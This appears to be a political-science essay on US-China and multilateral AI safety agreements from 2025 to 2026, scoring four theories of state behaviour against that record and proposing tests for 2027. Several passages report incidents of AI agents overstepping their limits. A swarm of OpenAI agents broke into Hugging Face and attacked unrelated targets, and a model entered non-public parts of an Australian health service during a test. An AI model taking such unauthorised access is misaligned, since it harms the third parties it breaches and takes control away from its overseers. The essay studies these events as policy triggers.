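About 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and had too little on national security. There was also little in it about catastrophe. Anthropic wanted more focus and urgency on AI's risks and on keeping democracies in the lead. So refusing to sign the statement was not quite the same as rejecting what the two countries had signed at Bletchley.

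A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries signed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives, and this time the United States, Britain and China all joined. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

The United States acted on that view at the United Nations in the same month, February 2026, when it voted against appointing the members of a new scientific panel of 40 experts. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favour. The General Assembly had agreed in August 2025 to create the panel and a dialogue among governments, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can summarise evidence but cannot require anything of governments, so it is not a safety agreement. It might still produce shared expert findings, which would matter if the danger itself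 drives policy.

### The call to pace the frontier

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 came from employees of rival AI companies. In July, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he thought AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

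Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would now be useful.

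His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The most ambitious agreement would be a worldwide limit that inspectors could check.

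Beijing focused on Amodei's wish to preserve the American lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry treated his essay as proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the US-based Asia Society asked what safety cooperation would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

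Trump was no more receptive. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. He also telephoned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, while Huang was on stage, and told the audience that Amodei's essay "won't stop our progress". Altman's suggestion that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an AI safety agreement persuaded neither of them.

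The interests view explains Beijing's refusal much better than Washington's. Suppose that avoiding a catastrophe is worth 3 to each country, and that freezing the American lead adds 2 for the United States and takes 2 from China. China then gains 1 and the United States gains 5. In Grieco's formula, with *k* at 1, China values the plan at 1 − (5 − 1) = −3 and refuses. The United States values it at 5 − (1 − 5) = 9 and should accept. A defender of the interests view could say that Trump expected China to cheat and catch up, which would make the plan worth far less to Washington. That may be right, but the defender would be changing the numbers after seeing the result. Washington's refusal also fits an individualist's dislike of restrictions and the commercial interests of companies that would lose sales.

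### The September deal

The two governments did agree on something smaller. Their officials discussed AI before the summit, and on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Ten days earlier, Forlini had quoted Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, as saying that any agreement was "a long way" off.

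ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of the dialogue. The American one calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one calls it an "AI Dialogue". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to Trump's term. The rest of the wording is nearly identical, though the White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026 and Beijing promised it "in" November.

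The deal is on the second rung, but neither side defined an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That definition might not have required a call to Beijing about the break-in at Hugging Face, since both companies were American. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a test in June. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, the incident would probably qualify, but nobody has said who would place the call or how the other side should respond. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure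 for an attack.

Kratsios insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but analysts valued the working groups it created. The interests view explains the deal well, because both countries would benefit from a warning and neither would fall behind by giving one. The deal also fits the view that the danger itself drives policy, since it followed the Hugging Face incident by about two months and resembles the agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl.

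### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, raised expectations for the next meeting between Trump and Xi. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would have been a small step towards the third rung. Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

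Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism.

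Bessent was more specific the next day, saying both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is still a declaration, because neither country can check how much the other's commanders rely on AI. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models, and that this competition would not affect the military agreement.

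It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for it. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that meeting as the round. But his account and the Chinese one describe a conversation between two presidents, not a session in which officials compared safety tests. Officials may have met privately.

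### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November, ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, France gathered a smaller group for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signatories. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed. So did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, and four non-profit organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

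The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting their models down. The signatories also promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked enforcement power. The declaration could become an information channel if the signatories keep their promise to share alerts.

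The Paris Call comes closer to a clumsy solution than any of the other agreements, because states, competing companies and campaigners all signed the same text. But egalitarians gained little, because the text gives campaigners no power to delay a model, as the public panel in the hypothetical testing standard could.

Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. This is only a proposal, for the kind of arrangement that Trump had just rejected in Shenzhen. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

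| Agreement | United States | China | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | signed | signed | declaration |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | signed | did not sign | declaration |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | signed | took no part | information channel |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | agreed | agreed | declaration |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | refused | signed | declaration |
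| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | signed | signed | declaration |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | agreed | agreed | information channel |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | did not sign | did not sign | declaration with a promise of alerts |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | agreed | agreed, by the American account | declaration |

### Scoring the predictions

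Of the four views, the one based on national values fits this record worst. The United States and Britain went from signing at Bletchley to refusing in Paris within 15 months, and both signed again a year later. Values that parents pass on to their children don't change that fast. Countries with similar values should also have made the same choices. Britain and the United States did, and both have very high individualism scores, but Australia, Canada and New Zealand also score high, and all three signed in Paris.

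The prediction about uncertainty avoidance is largely untested, because nobody has offered states binding limits. The Paris Call provides weak evidence. Hofstede's published scores for five of its six countries are 86 for France, 59 for Finland, 53 for the Netherlands, 50 for Norway and 48 for Canada. Their average is 59, slightly below the average of about 65 for the countries he first studied, and neither Japan nor South Korea signed.

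National values could still affect the tone of negotiations. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), Xi said during his September visit that China and the United States had different histories and cultures but that their peoples shared the same hope for a better life. Diplomats say this about most pairs of countries, and the cultural difference did not prevent the deal.

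The explanation based on the danger itself has a better record. Two agreements that involve sharing alerts followed the Hugging Face incident within four months. But the prediction allowed two years, and an agreement was likely in that time anyway. Three agreements reached the second rung or promised to in about three years. If such agreements came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any two-year period would be 1 − *e*⁻², or about 86%. Trump and Xi had also planned to meet whether or not OpenAI lost control of its models. The incident frightened even Altman, but neither government accepted any limit on development afterward. Earlier in the year, Washington had withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report.

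The interests view correctly predicts what the rivals agreed on. An incident channel and human control of military operations burden each side about equally, whereas slowing down on Amodei's terms would have left China behind. The view does not easily explain why Trump rejected those terms, or why American policy changed between Bletchley and Paris even though the main rival was the same.

Cultural theory predicts that agreements with a role for several worldviews last longer. It is too early to test this, because most of these agreements are only a few months or years old. The theory also predicts that countries' positions change when people with a different worldview take office. This prediction fits the United States best and other countries poorly.

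Britain's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit, and its Labour government later refused to sign the Paris statement. Labour is usually more willing than the Conservatives to regulate business, so the change of worldview should have made signing more likely. Xi was in power both when China did not sign the Seoul statement and when it signed the Paris one, although the two texts differed.

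| View | Result that fits best | Result that fits worst |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural theory | American policy on multilateral texts changed with the president | Britain refused in Paris under Labour |
| National values | Britain and the United States moved together | Both changed sides within 15 months |
| Interests | Rivals agreed on measures that cost neither its position | Washington rejected a slowdown meant to preserve its lead |
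| The danger itself | Two agreements on alerts followed a serious incident | Neither leading state accepted any limits |

### A new president or a new rival?

The American reversal of 2025 is the best evidence for cultural theory in this record. Biden's officials signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the Council of Europe convention. Trump's officials refused to sign the next major text three weeks after he took office, although public opinion had hardly changed and the danger remained.

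But the rivalry with China had changed too. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. It performed almost as well as the best American models at a much lower price, and within a week Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. By the time Vance reached Paris, the United States had both a new president and a more threatening competitor, so one refusal is not enough to tell which mattered more.

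Trump's government went on to oppose international control of AI in Paris, in New Delhi, at the United Nations and in Shenzhen, a consistent position over nearly two years. The New Delhi declaration was not much of an exception, because it asked only for voluntary cooperation. Cultural theory predicts a steady position under the same leadership. The interests view could also explain the consistency, since the contest with China continued throughout, but it does not easily explain why Biden signed more of these texts while facing the same contest.

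Biden and Trump had very different politics but pursued similar deals with China, as the interests view predicts. Biden's officials met Chinese officials in Geneva, and Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump set up a regular dialogue and extended the principle of human control to other military operations. The change of president therefore seems to better explain American policy on multilateral agreements, while interests better explain the deals with Beijing. Compared only with the refusal in Paris, the 2026 deal looks like more of a reversal than it was.

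Even the first half of this conclusion doesn't require a theory about AI risk. Trump had already taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, and many Republicans distrusted the United Nations long before frontier models became a concern. Cultural theorists could say that individualists distrust any distant authority. But an individualist government should also dislike telling companies where they may sell their chips. Trump's government did so three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and rivalry explains that decision more easily than individualism does.

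Britain is a further complication, because its refusal to sign the Paris text can be explained without a change of worldview. It depends on the United States for intelligence and defence, and its new government had good reason not to quarrel with Trump in his first month back in office. Its official objections to the text may also have been sincere.

This is a weak test because the predictions came after the outcomes. Anyone who already knows that the United States refused to sign in Paris can choose a prediction that fits, so a successful prediction is only weak evidence for a view. A failed one is more informative, so the poor performance of the national values view counts for more than the partial successes of the other three. The observations also depend on one another, since Britain may have followed the United States, and a single change of president accounts for much of the American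 record.

### Tests in 2027

Several events in 2027 could test the four views, if researchers record their expectations and classify the leaders involved beforehand. The first comes in January. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that the trade truce between the United States and China runs until 10 January. If the truce lapses, the incident channel will face its first serious strain. China has used such channels to show displeasure before, suspending military talks with the United States in 2022 in protest at an American politician's visit to Taiwan. The interests view and the view that the danger drives policy both predict that the incident channel will survive, because the two countries still need warnings during a quarrel.

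| Date in 2027 | Event | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Democrats take control of the US Congress | Cultural theory: votes on AI agreements divide by worldview, even within parties. Interests: majorities in both parties insist on keeping the lead over China. |
| 10 January | The US–China trade truce expires | Interests and the danger itself: the incident channel keeps working even if the truce ends. |
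| Spring | France elects a president and Finland a parliament | Cultural theory: new leaders with a different worldview leave or ignore the Paris Call. Interests: they keep it. |
| During the year | Switzerland hosts the next AI summit, and the UN dialogue meets in New York | National values: countries with similar values sign or refuse together. |
| During the year | Britain chairs the G20 | Interests: rivals accept shared testing only if it costs them about the same. |
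| Autumn | The Chinese Communist Party holds its congress | Cultural theory: China keeps its position unless the worldview of its leadership changes. |
| 23 November | Guterres's deadline for a global framework | The danger itself: states go beyond declarations if another serious incident has occurred. |

The French election may be the best of these tests for cultural theory. Macron cannot run for a third consecutive term, so somebody new will inherit an agreement that he championed, while France's rivals, its leading AI company and the agreement's text stay much the same. Formally leaving the Paris Call would be a clear sign, but France could stay in it and do nothing, so a better measure would be whether French officials still share alerts about incidents a year after the election.

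The G20 could show whether countries can agree to stronger commitments with the United States taking part. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), the British government wants to take international AI standards to the group in 2027. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. If the same American government accepted common tests after a serious incident, the danger itself would explain the change better than worldview. If it accepted them only when China took on equal burdens, that would support the interests view. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since both cultural theory and rivalry could explain it.

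An incident could also test the new channel at any time. If a Chinese model broke into an American company's systems, researchers could find out whether Beijing warned Washington before the company did, and whether the two governments then agreed on a clearer definition of an incident. Silence after a serious break-in would count against the view that shared danger brings rivals together. It would also count against the interests view, unless Beijing had something specific to lose by giving a warning, such as revealing a secret model.
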